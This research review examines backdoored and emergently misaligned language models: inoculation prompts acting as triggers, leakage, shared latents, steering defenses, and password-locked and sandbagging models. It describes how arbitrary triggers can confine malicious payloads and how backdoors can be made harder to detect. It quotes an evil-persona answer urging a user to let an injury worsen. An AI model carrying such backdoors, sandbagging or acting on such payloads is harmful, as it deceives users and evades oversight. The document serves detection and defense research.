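Inoculation prompting resembles training a trigger, since every bad example in training includes a request for bad behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". After training, even innocent prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" led the model to give misaligned answers. These prompts did not have that effect on GPT-4.1 without this training or on a model trained on secure code.

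They also tried to inoculate against the Hitler persona with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models almost never called themselves Hitler, even when the formatting instruction was present. With the inoculation prompt, they did so nearly every time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the persona. The results depended heavily on chance in training. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced Hitler in 0% of answers from some models and 90% from others. When the inoculation prompt was instead about a well-known person of the 20th century, only close paraphrases of it triggered the persona.

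*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes similar behavior when the inoculation prompts contain an invented token. Models often still misbehave when a prompt negates the inoculation prompt or replaces the token with English synonyms. The inoculation prompt can evidently cue misbehavior even when the model isn't following it as an instruction.

The untrained model matters most as a control when the cue is a request to be evil. In a 2026 forum post, *Inoculation prompting hides misalignment rather than removing it*, a researcher trained copies of Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice under different system prompts. One copy had the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, and another had neutral facts, such as a sentence about mosquitoes in Iceland. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers to eight general questions.

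| System prompt at test time | Fine-tuned model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." | 22.6% | 0.2% |
| "Iceland has many mosquitoes everywhere." | 22.9% | 0.0% |
| "Venus rotates in the opposite direction." | 21.6% | 0.0% |
| "Respond using complete sentences only." | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The first row is for the copy trained with the evil prompt, and the others are for the copy trained with neutral facts. The evil prompt has the same effect on the control, a model that never saw any bad advice, so the 36.8% is not evidence that training added hidden misalignment. The mosquito sentence is a real trigger because it has no effect on the untrained model. The sentence about Venus is also a real trigger, although it never appeared in training. Apparently almost any statement of fact works as a trigger, but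 the one instruction tested did not. Ordinary system prompts are full of factual statements, such as today's date, so a model like this could misbehave in normal use without an attacker.

These effects are weaker when the training data resembles what the model would write anyway. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt requesting them. The same prompt later produced 11.6% misaligned answers to general questions when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. In DeepSeek-V3.1, keeping the written reasoning in the training data roughly halved the rate, from 6.3% to 3.1%. These results may partly explain why inoculation works well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own outputs, including their reasoning. MacDiarmid and colleagues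 report that inoculation reduces emergent misalignment in that setting by 75 to 90%.

### What keeps a behavior in its context

Some of these triggers confine the payload well and others poorly. To explain the difference, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* that a chat model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when given no instructions, which influences its behavior under every other prompt. Training under a prompt that leaves the default persona in place should therefore change behavior everywhere, while training under a prompt that calls up a very different character should mostly change that character.

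They measure how well a behavior stays in its context as its *narrowness*,

$$\Delta = B_{\text{train}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} B_i,$$

where $B_{\text{train}}$ is the percentage of answers showing the behavior under the training prompt, and the $B_i$ are the percentages under $n$ other prompts that don't ask for it. If a model misbehaves in 60% of answers under its training prompt and in 50% under the others, its narrowness is only 10.

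Zhao and colleagues located a system prompt's persona by averaging the model's activations at the last input token over 10,000 web passages that followed the prompt. They defined its distance from the default persona as one minus the cosine between this average and the average without a system prompt. They computed this distance before fine-tuning, then trained 120 models on four behaviors, including reward hacking, sycophancy and a habit of mentioning goblins. Behaviors learned under more distant prompts stayed narrower, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

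They also changed the distance deliberately. Before teaching a model to hack rewards under a "playful mentor" prompt, they trained it to respond to web text under that prompt as it would by default. This reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014, and the narrowness of the learned reward hacking fell from 18.5 to about zero. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins, so distance does not fully explain it.

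Activation patching shows roughly where the difference lies. Zhao and colleagues restored the original model's activations at either the system prompt or the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Narrow behaviors depended more on the system prompt, and broad ones more on the opening tokens, which are the same in every conversation. The "assistant persona" latent that Dupré la Tour found in GPT-4o is also most active at the start of the assistant's turn, so the two results may concern the same mechanism.

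"Persona" may again be too specific a word. One of the training prompts was a string of random tokens, which hardly describes a character but still has a distance from the default. The distance might instead measure how strongly a prompt marks the state from which the model begins its answer. Training can easily use a strong mark as a trigger, just as a larger trigger feature receives more credit in the dilution study's regression model. The persona explanation and this one both predict the correlation, and the experiments don't separate them.

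On either reading, an arbitrary, unremarkable cue should make a leaky backdoor. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, all with the same trigger as the system prompt. They asked general questions outside finance under that trigger and under five other prompts. For some models, they added a training penalty that kept answers without a system prompt close to the original model's.

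| Trigger | Ordinary training: with trigger | Ordinary training: other prompts | With penalty: with trigger | With penalty: other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |
| A random deployment code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| "You are a homunculus" | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |

The mean narrowness is 19.9 with ordinary training and between 56.6 and 65.4 with the penalty. When the trigger was the session number, ordinary training on triggered examples alone hardly produced a backdoor. Misbehavior leaked least with the homunculus, the only trigger that describes a character. Protecting the default persona confined the misbehavior to the trigger without weakening it, so the model could use even the session number as a switch, and ordinary training had merely not required it to.

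Saxena's *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) seems to show the opposite. Saxena trained three models only on bad medical advice, with no good examples for contrast, and every training prompt included an instruction to enclose the answer in start and end tags. The models gave misaligned answers 12.2 to 22.8% of the time with the instruction and 0 to 1.0% of the time without it.

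Much of the conflict comes from the training data. When Saxena trained the same Llama model that Zhao and colleagues used on risky financial advice, it gave misaligned answers 21.25% of the time with the trigger and 13.75% without it. The 7.5-point gap is about the same as for the session number. Saxena suggests that financial data causes more misalignment without the trigger because ideas like risk and investment are part of so much general knowledge.

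Saxena's cue also differs from a session number because it is an instruction that changes the text of the answer. Every harmful answer in training began with the start tag, so the misbehavior could depend on the model having just written that tag.

Saxena also found that reworded instructions still worked at about half strength, and that a model trained to open with "it looks like a duck" misbehaved just as readily when told to say that something quacks like a duck. Saxena takes this as evidence that the model responds to the trigger's meaning rather than its exact wording. But all the rewordings kept the tags or the word "duck", so shared words could explain the results equally well.

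### Leakage as a cost of reuse

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) uses *leakage* to mean unwanted behavior that appears without being requested in the prompt. For a backdoor, this means the payload appears without its trigger. There is reason to expect more leakage when the payload is shared.

In the toy example about Peru, the model answers Lima if its knowledge of geography, the first entry of the activation, exceeds the sum of deference and an idle third entry. Suppose that fine-tuning adds a push after the trigger and also doubles the weight of the entry it pushes. If that entry is deference, the change also affects users who never type the trigger. When a mildly pushy user produces the activation $h = (3, 1.6, 0)$, the model used to answer Lima, but now $2 \times 1.6 = 3.2$ exceeds 3 and it answers Quito. Doubling the weight of the idle entry changes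 nothing without the trigger, because that entry is then always 0. A disposition that existed before fine-tuning already has many causes, such as pushy users or villains in role-play, and strengthening it makes all of them more effective.

Backdoors with very specific payloads rarely activate without the trigger. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) covers 75 small backdoored models that repeat a trained response when triggered. On 1,000 prompts without the trigger, 59 of the models never produced the response, and the other 16 each produced it at most five times. Zhao and colleagues' financial models, by contrast, misbehaved in 28 to 49% of answers without the trigger.

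The comparison isn't fair, though. The prompts in the first study carry a tag marking them as clean, which gives the model a second cue, whereas Zhao and colleagues' models had only bad examples. Specific payloads can also leak badly, even when they don't involve a misaligned disposition. When Zhao and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", goblins appeared in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. Saxena's medical models leaked almost nothing, despite a broad payload. Leakage is therefore a likely side effect of reuse, but an inspector can't tell from its presence or absence whether a particular payload is shared.

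Changing the training data can also reduce leakage. Dymkiewicz and colleagues used examples that showed a wanted trait without the unwanted one, and paired them with varied prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait. All the other examples carried an inoculation prompt. The clean examples were only 5% of the data, repeated until they made up a quarter of the training, yet leakage fell in all six combinations of model and trait. It rose substantially when the clean examples were contaminated with bad answers. In another version, the misbehavior largely required both the inoculation prompt and a password, and wrong passwords had much less effect.

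Dymkiewicz and colleagues mean this as a safeguard, but an attacker could use the same method to build a backdoor that is harder to detect. Leakage gives a tester who doesn't know the trigger some chance of noticing the payload, mainly when whoever trained the model, deliberately or not, used little clean data. Even then, the leaks may be hard to find. In the study of 75 models, they came from only 20 prompts, most of which asked the model to transform an input, for example by decoding a cipher. A tester who drew 100 of the 1,000 prompts at random would have about a 40% chance of seeing the leakiest model leak at least once.

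### Predicting which prompts bring the behavior back

The words of a prompt don't reliably predict whether it will work as a trigger, as the sentences about mosquitoes and unexpected characters show. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, instead studied the hidden state a prompt produces in the model. They trained Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five kinds of bad advice, always under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. Without a system prompt, the 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers only 1.2% of the time on average.

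For each of many test prompts, Kwon and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token before the answer and computed its cosine similarity to the average activation on the inoculated training examples. They measured misbehavior on separate questions, so the two measurements shared no content. They also ran the experiment with a harmless trait, training the model to write in capital letters under a prompt that requested them. The table gives the rank correlations between this similarity and how strongly a prompt brought the behavior back.

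| | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The text measure comes from a separate embedding model that places prompts with similar meanings close together. It fails completely for capital letters, where some prompts discourage capitals but otherwise resemble the training prompt. The fine-tuned model's activations are evidently a better guide to which prompts it will treat as the same situation. A developer could use them to rank prompts for testing, but only if they know the bad training data, because they need its average activation for comparison.

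Part of the correlation for misalignment may not come from a learned trigger. Some prompts that put the model in a state like the one for "malicious, evil assistant" directly request bad advice, and the untrained model in the forum post followed one such request in 39.7% of answers. Kwon and colleagues didn't subtract the untrained model's rate for each prompt before computing the correlations.

The rate of misbehavior also doesn't show how the model produces it. A model that answers well without its trigger may have no general disposition to misbehave, or it may have one that is inactive, and its answers would be the same either way. Broad misbehavior under the trigger makes the second more likely, but training could have created both the disposition and its dependence on the trigger. The activations at the end of a prompt don't settle this either. They could resemble those from the training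 context because the model recognizes the cue, because the misbehavior has already begun, or both. Separating these explanations would require changing the activations along a known persona direction while the trigger is present and checking whether the misbehavior stops.

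## Measurements of persona and shared features inside triggered models

In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured activations along a persona direction while a trigger switched misbehavior on and off. They did not change the activations to see whether the misbehavior would stop.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B to play a bad character only when a trigger was present, a set-up they call a *persona switch*. The characters were an evil, a sycophantic and a hallucinating assistant. For each character, 500 training examples had a trigger before the user's question and an in-character answer written by GPT-5. Another 500 had the same kind of question, no trigger and a good answer. In one example, a user's ankle hurts after cold showers, and the evil assistant advises the user to let the problem "fester and worsen" and looks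 forward to chronic pain.

A judge model then rated how strongly new answers showed each trait. Ratings for the trained trait rose sharply with the trigger, while the other two stayed low. Without the trigger, all three stayed near the untrained model's level. This separation is much cleaner than in the financial models that Zhao and colleagues trained on triggered examples alone, probably because of the 500 good answers.

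### An "evil" measurement that rises with the trigger

Su and colleagues built an evil vector using Chen and colleagues' method. They averaged the activations over each answer and projected the average onto this vector. In a Qwen model trained on health questions, the projection stayed near baseline without the trigger and rose sharply with it. Answers with larger projections were rated more evil.

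We would see this if the trigger pushes the model along an existing persona direction, but probably also if the backdoor had its own mechanism. The projection is averaged over the answer's tokens, and a model that has just written three gleeful sentences about chronic pain will represent gleeful cruelty, whatever caused it to write them. To separate the two explanations, one could have the original model read the same answers and measure its projection. Only the amount by which the backdoored model's projection exceeds the original's would need explaining. Measuring at the last token before the answer would also help. Su and colleagues report neither measurement.

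In Su and colleagues' worked example, the trigger "persona:evil" names the trait, and both the training answers and the vector come from models told to be evil. It would be surprising if these did not align. They also list "SUDO" as a trigger, and results for that word alone would be more informative because it has nothing to do with evil.

They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. This matters because a direction can follow a persona closely and still have little effect on what the model says, as an experiment on a different direction shows. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then called 41 to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3 to 6% normally, and their activations moved along the "truth" direction to match.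 But removing the truth directions reduced the effect by only 0 to 13%. A probe at the position of the answer accounted for just 1 to 18% of the effect, even though its output had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.94 with the answer.

### Usable harm and empty agreement

Su and colleagues also tested the triggered characters on 100 harmful requests, none of which resembled the health questions. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained something usable, such as working code or step-by-step instructions.

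| Payload | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Evil character | 89% | 95% |
| Hallucinating character | 82% | 88% |
| Sycophantic character | 58% | 44% |
| Older backdoors with short or long trigger phrases | 0% | 0% |

The older backdoors came from training on harmful requests that contained the trigger, paired with compliant answers. These models opened with something like "Sure, here is a" and then gave nothing useful. Without the trigger, the character models still refused 92 to 97% of the requests.

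A payload made from a character may draw on the model's skills more than one made from phrases, but the comparison is uneven. The character models got both the trigger and a prompt suited to their character, such as one telling the model that it is "intellectually superior and ethically unconstrained", while the older backdoors got only their triggers. Such prompts can have a large effect without a trigger. In models trained to be evil all the time, they produced usable harmful output 76% and 81% of the time, though they almost never worked in untrained models. The table does show that harmful behavior spreads beyond the training material. Malicious health advice contains no working code, so the skill to write it must have come from elsewhere in the model.

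The hallucinating character's results are hard to explain by malice. It learned to make up facts confidently, yet it gave usable harmful answers almost as often as the evil character. Its prompt required a definite answer and defined any caveat as a failure, which may be enough to suppress refusals in a model that has learned to disregard accuracy.

A harmful backdoor may not need a bad persona. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined the hidden states of backdoored models and concluded that the trigger makes them process harmful requests as benign. Such a model could explain how to make a poison as helpfully as it answers a harmless question. The two explanations predict different answers to harmless questions. A model with an evil persona gives bad advice, as Su and colleagues' models do about ankles, whereas a model that only processes harmful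 requests as benign should give good advice.

### Five features that several backdoors share

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, did intervene on the activations, and on a much wider range of payloads. They built six kinds of backdoor:

- *Jailbreak*: the model complies with harmful requests.
- *Refusal*: it refuses harmless ones, such as translating a sentence about the weather.
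- *Password-locking*: it refuses to answer anything until the user gives a password.
- *Watching*: it replies "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" to any question.
- *Country*: it gives dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country, for example to a parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product.
- *Sentiment*: it mislabels the sentiment of a text. They made one version by fine-tuning with LoRA and another with BadEdit, a method that writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

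To find features, they ran the original Qwen3-8B and a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts and passed both sets of activations through an SAE with about 65,000 latents. For latent $i$, they computed the average difference

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\left[z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{clean}}\right]$$

and kept the ten latents with the largest differences, up or down. They did this for jailbreak, password-locking and Watching only. Five latents were in at least two of the three top tens, and Mahmoud and colleagues used these five for steering all the backdoors, including the ones that had played no part in the selection.

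Three random lists of ten from 65,000 would share a latent less than once in 200 tries, so the overlap isn't chance. But each model was compared with the original model, so any latent that fine-tuning tends to shift, with or without a backdoor, could appear on all three lists. Password-locking and Watching also shared their training source and the set of math problems used to find their latents. Models fine-tuned on the same data without the triggered examples would have been a better baseline.

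In each cell of the steering results below, the first number is the percentage by which attack success fell when the researchers suppressed the latent on triggered prompts. The second is the percentage of *untriggered* prompts on which the payload appeared when they amplified it.

| Latent | Jailbreak | Watching | Password-locking | Refusal (held out) | Country (held out) | Sentiment, LoRA (held out) | Sentiment, BadEdit (held out) |
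|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3459 | 98 / 58 | 100 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
| 25828 | 89 / 2 | 97 / 98 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| 33881 | 98 / 44 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 94 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
| 40485 | 16 / 68 | 3 / 36 | 0 / 100 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
| 59906 | 56 / 72 | 100 / 47 | 0 / 83 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

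Suppressing latent 33881 cut the LoRA sentiment backdoor by 96% and Watching by 8%. Suppressing latent 3459 stopped Watching completely but had no effect on refusal. The backdoor written directly into the weights responded weakly to every intervention. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that it overlaps only partly with the others.

In password-locking, the trigger restores good behavior rather than removing it. The model is locked by default, so "inducing the payload" means getting it to answer without the password. Four of the five latents did this at least 83% of the time. Suppressing them on prompts with the password never locked the model again.

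### What the shared features might do

Latent 25828 is the most informative because suppressing it reduced two opposite payloads. Suppression stopped 89% of jailbreaks, in which the model complies when it should refuse, and all of the refusals, in which the model refuses when it should comply. The latent is therefore unlikely to represent either compliance or refusal.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the shared features form a "behavioral-mode switch" that moves the model into whatever mode the attacker trained. Watching fits this well, since amplifying latent 25828 made the backdoored model print its fixed phrase on 98% of untriggered prompts. The same direction has quite different effects in the other backdoored models, so it can't contain the phrase. Fine-tuning must have stored the phrase somewhere else, and the latent releases it. On this reading, the backdoors share part of the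 link, while at least some of the payload is dedicated to each backdoor. This is nearly the reverse of the simplest model of reuse, in which training builds a new link to an existing payload.

Another possibility is that suppressing a heavily used latent just damages the model. A garbled answer is neither harmful nor a refusal, so it would count as a success against both backdoors. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report how coherent the steered answers were or how random directions compare. That comparison matters because even blocking a random token weakened the backdoors in Khilar's small models.

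Damage is a poor explanation for the Watching result, because garbled text won't contain a particular sentence. It more plausibly explains the sentiment result, where the model chooses between only a couple of labels. A push that makes the model give the attacker's label to every text would look like perfect induction. This may well have happened with another direction in the study, which induced both sentiment backdoors on 100% of untriggered prompts but suppressed them by less than 4%.

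Other work also suggests that different backdoors have something in common. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) added known backdoors to models that already contained unknown ones. They observed that the old and new backdoors aggregate, and they based a defense on this. Sharing within one model is easier to explain than sharing between separately trained models, because the later backdoor can reuse what the model learned from the earlier one.

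Mahmoud and colleagues also found a backdoor that shares no features with the others. They trained Qwen3-8B on prompts dated 2027 paired with Israeli content and prompts from other years paired with dishes from various countries. When asked in 2027 for the world's best intelligence agency, the model answered "Mossad". The five latents barely responded to this backdoor and could not reliably suppress it. Only two latents controlled it consistently, and both are specific to Hebrew text and Israel. This payload therefore reuses ordinary features for its subject, which a search only for overlap between backdoors would miss.

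### Whether any of this is a misaligned persona

Labeling a positive film review as negative isn't obviously malicious, nor is declining to translate a sentence. If the same latent controls these behaviors and dangerous medical advice, "misaligned persona" seems the wrong name for it.

A harmless behavior could still involve a persona. The OpenAI team found that training GPT-4o on wrong answers to mathematics questions made it broadly misaligned, so a model may associate even dull errors with a bad character. But refusal and password-locking involve no such errors, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether amplifying the five latents makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Without such a test, there is little reason to call the latents a persona.

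A second direction in the same study is a better candidate. Following earlier work on sleeper agents, Mahmoud and colleagues asked a backdoored model 50 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", and subtracted the average activation for one kind of answer from the average for the other. The resulting direction, which they call a defection probe, uses no information about any trigger. The table shows how much steering against it weakened each backdoor, and how well it separated triggered from clean prompts in Qwen3-8B when they transferred it from the jailbreak model.

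| Backdoor | Fall in attack success | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 44.0% | source of the direction |
| Country | 38.4% | 0.83 |
| Watching | 15.0% | 0.44 |
| Refusal | 4.0% | 0.35 |
| Sentiment, LoRA | 3.8% | 0.47 |
| Sentiment, BadEdit | 1.0% | 0.49 |

The direction matters most for the two harmful payloads, as we would expect if harmful backdoors draw on a general disposition to misbehave in addition to whatever the five latents do. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the country backdoor again had the highest AUC, at 0.81. The pattern is absent from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and the larger Gemma, where the direction picked out refusal at least as well. The evidence is therefore only suggestive, and it also lacks a random-direction control.

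Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a classifier on the ten latents that shifted most in the jailbreak backdoor and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its average AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models, usually better than the alternatives they tried. The average for Qwen3-8B seems to leave out the BadEdit backdoor, where the classifier was close to chance at 0.52. The classifier also did poorly on the country backdoor in Qwen3-8B, with an AUC of 0.60 compared with 0.83 for the defection probe, so the shared latents and the general misalignment direction evidently carry different information.

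It is also unclear how much of the classifier's success comes from the backdoor. Each clean test prompt was a triggered prompt with the trigger deleted, so a feature that responds to any odd phrase would separate the two sets. Testing the classifier on harmless odd phrases, as Khilar did with near-copies of "Quartz ledger:", would show whether it detects backdoors or just odd phrases.

Another experiment removed the shared directions during training, much as Nadaf did with the persona subspace. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced attack success after training on the backdoor data from 95% to 3% for jailbreak, from 89% to 2% for country and from 100% to 0% for Watching. Refusal was harder to prevent. In the smallest Gemma model, attack success for the country backdoor fell only from 32% to 29%.

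These effects are large, but the backdoors tested include two of the three used to select the latents. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for side effects with MMLU, a test with four options per question, and found similar scores with and without the removal. For the two largest Qwen models, both scores were about 25%, the level expected from guessing, so the test cannot detect side effects in those models. As with steering, removing a random set of equally active directions would show whether these particular ones matter.

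### Sixteen backdoors and a generic direction

In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported a much less encouraging result in *Ghost Hunt*. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which are open models that someone has altered to remove their ability to refuse. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosts more than 9,000 models with that word in their names. Anyone who uploads one could also add a backdoor, and the change would not stand out because the model's weights already differ from the original's.

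The researchers tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering. A direction derived from six generic questions, of the kind used for the defection probe, worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but the owner of a suspect model doesn't know the trigger. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

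Much of the apparent contradiction with Mahmoud and colleagues disappears when we compare similar methods. Their defection probe is the closest match to the direction in *Ghost Hunt*, and it also did very little against refusal and sentiment. Their strong results came from latents selected using triggered prompts, and Harabor and colleagues likewise did better with a direction built from the trigger. Both studies therefore suggest that general questions about misbehavior are a poor way to find the direction that a backdoor uses.

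Suppressing the latents that Mahmoud and colleagues selected from three backdoors also weakened other backdoors. In principle, a defender could therefore plant some backdoors of their own, find the latents they share and suppress those in the suspect model. Choosing a latent is difficult because the best one depends on the backdoor. Latent 33881 is the best choice against the LoRA sentiment backdoor but nearly useless against Watching, and the defender would need triggered prompts to learn which latent works.

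The size of the push could also explain some of the gap. Suppose the trigger moves the activations along $v$, and stopping the payload requires moving them back by 3 units. Steering along $v$ takes a push of 3. Steering along a direction with a cosine of only 0.2 with $v$ takes a push of $3/0.2 = 15$, of which about 14.7 units are perpendicular to $v$ and change whatever else the model represents there. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with $v$, so it would need a push of nearly 190 units. A generic direction only slightly better aligned than a random one would break the model long before it stopped the backdoor, so a test would show no advantage over a random one.

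Even this arithmetic assumes that the model responds to a direction in proportion to the steering strength, which is often false. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on the strength. Hewitt also made two vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. So a latent that controls several backdoors at different strengths need not represent a single concept they share. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report the strengths used for the results in their table.

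In earlier work, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues moved steering vectors between models and reported a transfer rate of 96%. However, their models belonged to the same family and had trained on identical backdoor data, and they used a learned mapping from one model's activations to the other's. Their result is compatible with the failure of a single push in *Ghost Hunt*, because related models may use corresponding directions with different coordinates.

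The type of payload probably matters too. If a general misalignment direction affects only harmful payloads, as the defection-probe results hint, then steering against it should fail to stop backdoors that print a slogan or flip a label, even when the steering is well chosen. A fair test of the persona hypothesis would steer against the same direction in harmful and harmless backdoors and compare both with random directions.

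Finally, the studies may define switching off a backdoor differently. The forum post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* notes that the usual metric can check for one exact output. If a model was trained to say "I am sorry. I cannot help with that", its backdoor then counts as switched off when it says "We are sorry" instead. Harabor and colleagues add that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers. Any steering result needs a measure of coherence and a test of ordinary usefulness, but Mahmoud and colleagues give neither for the results in their table.

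### How a constant push can produce a conditional behavior

All these experiments treat a backdoor as a change in the activations that occurs when the trigger appears. Wang and colleagues, who studied out-of-context reasoning, made a risk backdoor in Gemma that is a counterexample, because they added the same vector with and without the trigger.

Their preferred explanation depends on how attention works. They added the vector only at the last token before the answer. Each attention head computes a *query* for that token and a *key* and a *value* for every earlier token. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head copies to the last position. Adding a vector to the last token changes its queries and therefore which earlier tokens the heads copy from.

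Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prompt has ten earlier tokens, one of them the trigger, and that every key matches the query equally well. Each token then gets a tenth of the attention. Say the trigger's value contains 5 units of "risk" and the others contain none. The last token receives 0.5 units, too little to change the answer. Now add a vector that raises the match with the trigger's key by 4 and leaves the other matches alone. The trigger's share of the attention becomes

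$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + 9} \approx 0.86,$$

and the last token receives about 4.3 units of risk. If the trigger isn't in the prompt, no key matches the added vector, and the last token receives no risk at all. The added vector was the same in both cases. What differed was whether there was anything in the prompt for it to find.

This fits the finding that restoring the original model's queries disables the backdoor. Wang and colleagues call that evidence preliminary. It shows that the backdoor depends on the altered queries, but not that the trigger's values point towards risk.

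If the explanation is right, training added only the vector. The backdoor reuses the original model's keys and values for the trigger, the attention heads that read them, and the later layers that turn risk into an answer. The explanation also suggests that the trigger must already have some value that points in a useful direction. Because a model has many heads in many layers, this condition may not be hard to meet for a payload as simple as preferring the riskier of two options, but it would be for the fixed phrase in Watching.

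Ordinary fine-tuning may not find this solution. Wang and colleagues showed that their LoRA fine-tunes for other tasks amount to nearly constant vectors, but they did not include the backdoor task in that measurement. *ProjLens* (2026) studied models that take images as well as text, and found that a backdoor trained into the component that converts images into tokens shifts all the image tokens along one common direction, by an amount that varies from token to token. This shift has the form $h' = h + g(x)\,v$, where $g$ depends on the input rather than being nearly constant.

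Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. They studied fine-tuned models with backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the base model. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses the functions neurons had acquired in pretraining.

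Whether fine-tuning adds a constant vector or a switch affects how to measure a triggered model. Comparing triggered with untriggered prompts cancels a constant vector, because it is present in both, and leaves only the information that attention moved from the trigger. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original on ordinary prompts would reveal the constant vector even without the trigger, but would miss the risk-related information that the vector helps attention collect from the trigger.

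## Circuit tracing of triggers that switch on an ordinary skill

Researchers can more easily test whether a trigger reuses an ordinary skill than whether it reuses a general disposition to misbehave, because nobody is sure what that disposition looks like inside a clean model. A model that knows French will continue a French text in French, so researchers can trace how it does that, trace what happens when a trigger makes it write French after an English text, and compare the two.

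### Changing when a model uses a skill

The idea that fine-tuning mostly changes when a model uses a skill, and not the skill itself, predates the research on personas. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small models that process artificial strings. One model had learned in pretraining to count how often "a" occurs in a string. They fine-tuned it to count "b" instead, on strings that contained exactly one more "b" than "a". A model can get these right by counting "a" and adding one, and apparently it learned to do so. When the researchers deleted just 5 to 15 neurons, the model became good at counting "a" again and worse at counting "b". They call a small addition like this a *wrapper*. The clearest wrappers came from fine-tuning with a small learning rate.

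They also took models that write simple children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop using plot twists. After one version of this training, 12% of stories still had a twist. Thirty steps of training on twists then raised the share to 56%. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but the same 30 steps raised its share only to 31%. The first model had therefore probably kept much of its old skill.

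Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden skills without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good answer often recovered most of the skill. One answer can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the skill. Unlocking one skill also tended to unlock others, even those locked with different passwords.

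In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained 70-billion-parameter models to underperform on certain tests. A single correct demonstration also restored full performance in these models, but demonstrations of tasks on which they were not underperforming did not help. The researchers warn that a password lock may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises from a model's own goals.

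Studies of larger models support the wrapper idea only in part. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compared fine-tunes of the same base model and found that they mostly reweight a common set of activation channels for mathematics and science. But *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) found that whether the idea holds depends on the kind of training. The study built hybrids in which a base model writes the text and steering vectors push it towards reasoning steps, such as checking a result. A trained reasoning model helps choose when to apply the vectors. If training had taught only *when* to take each step, the hybrid should have done about as well as the reasoning model.

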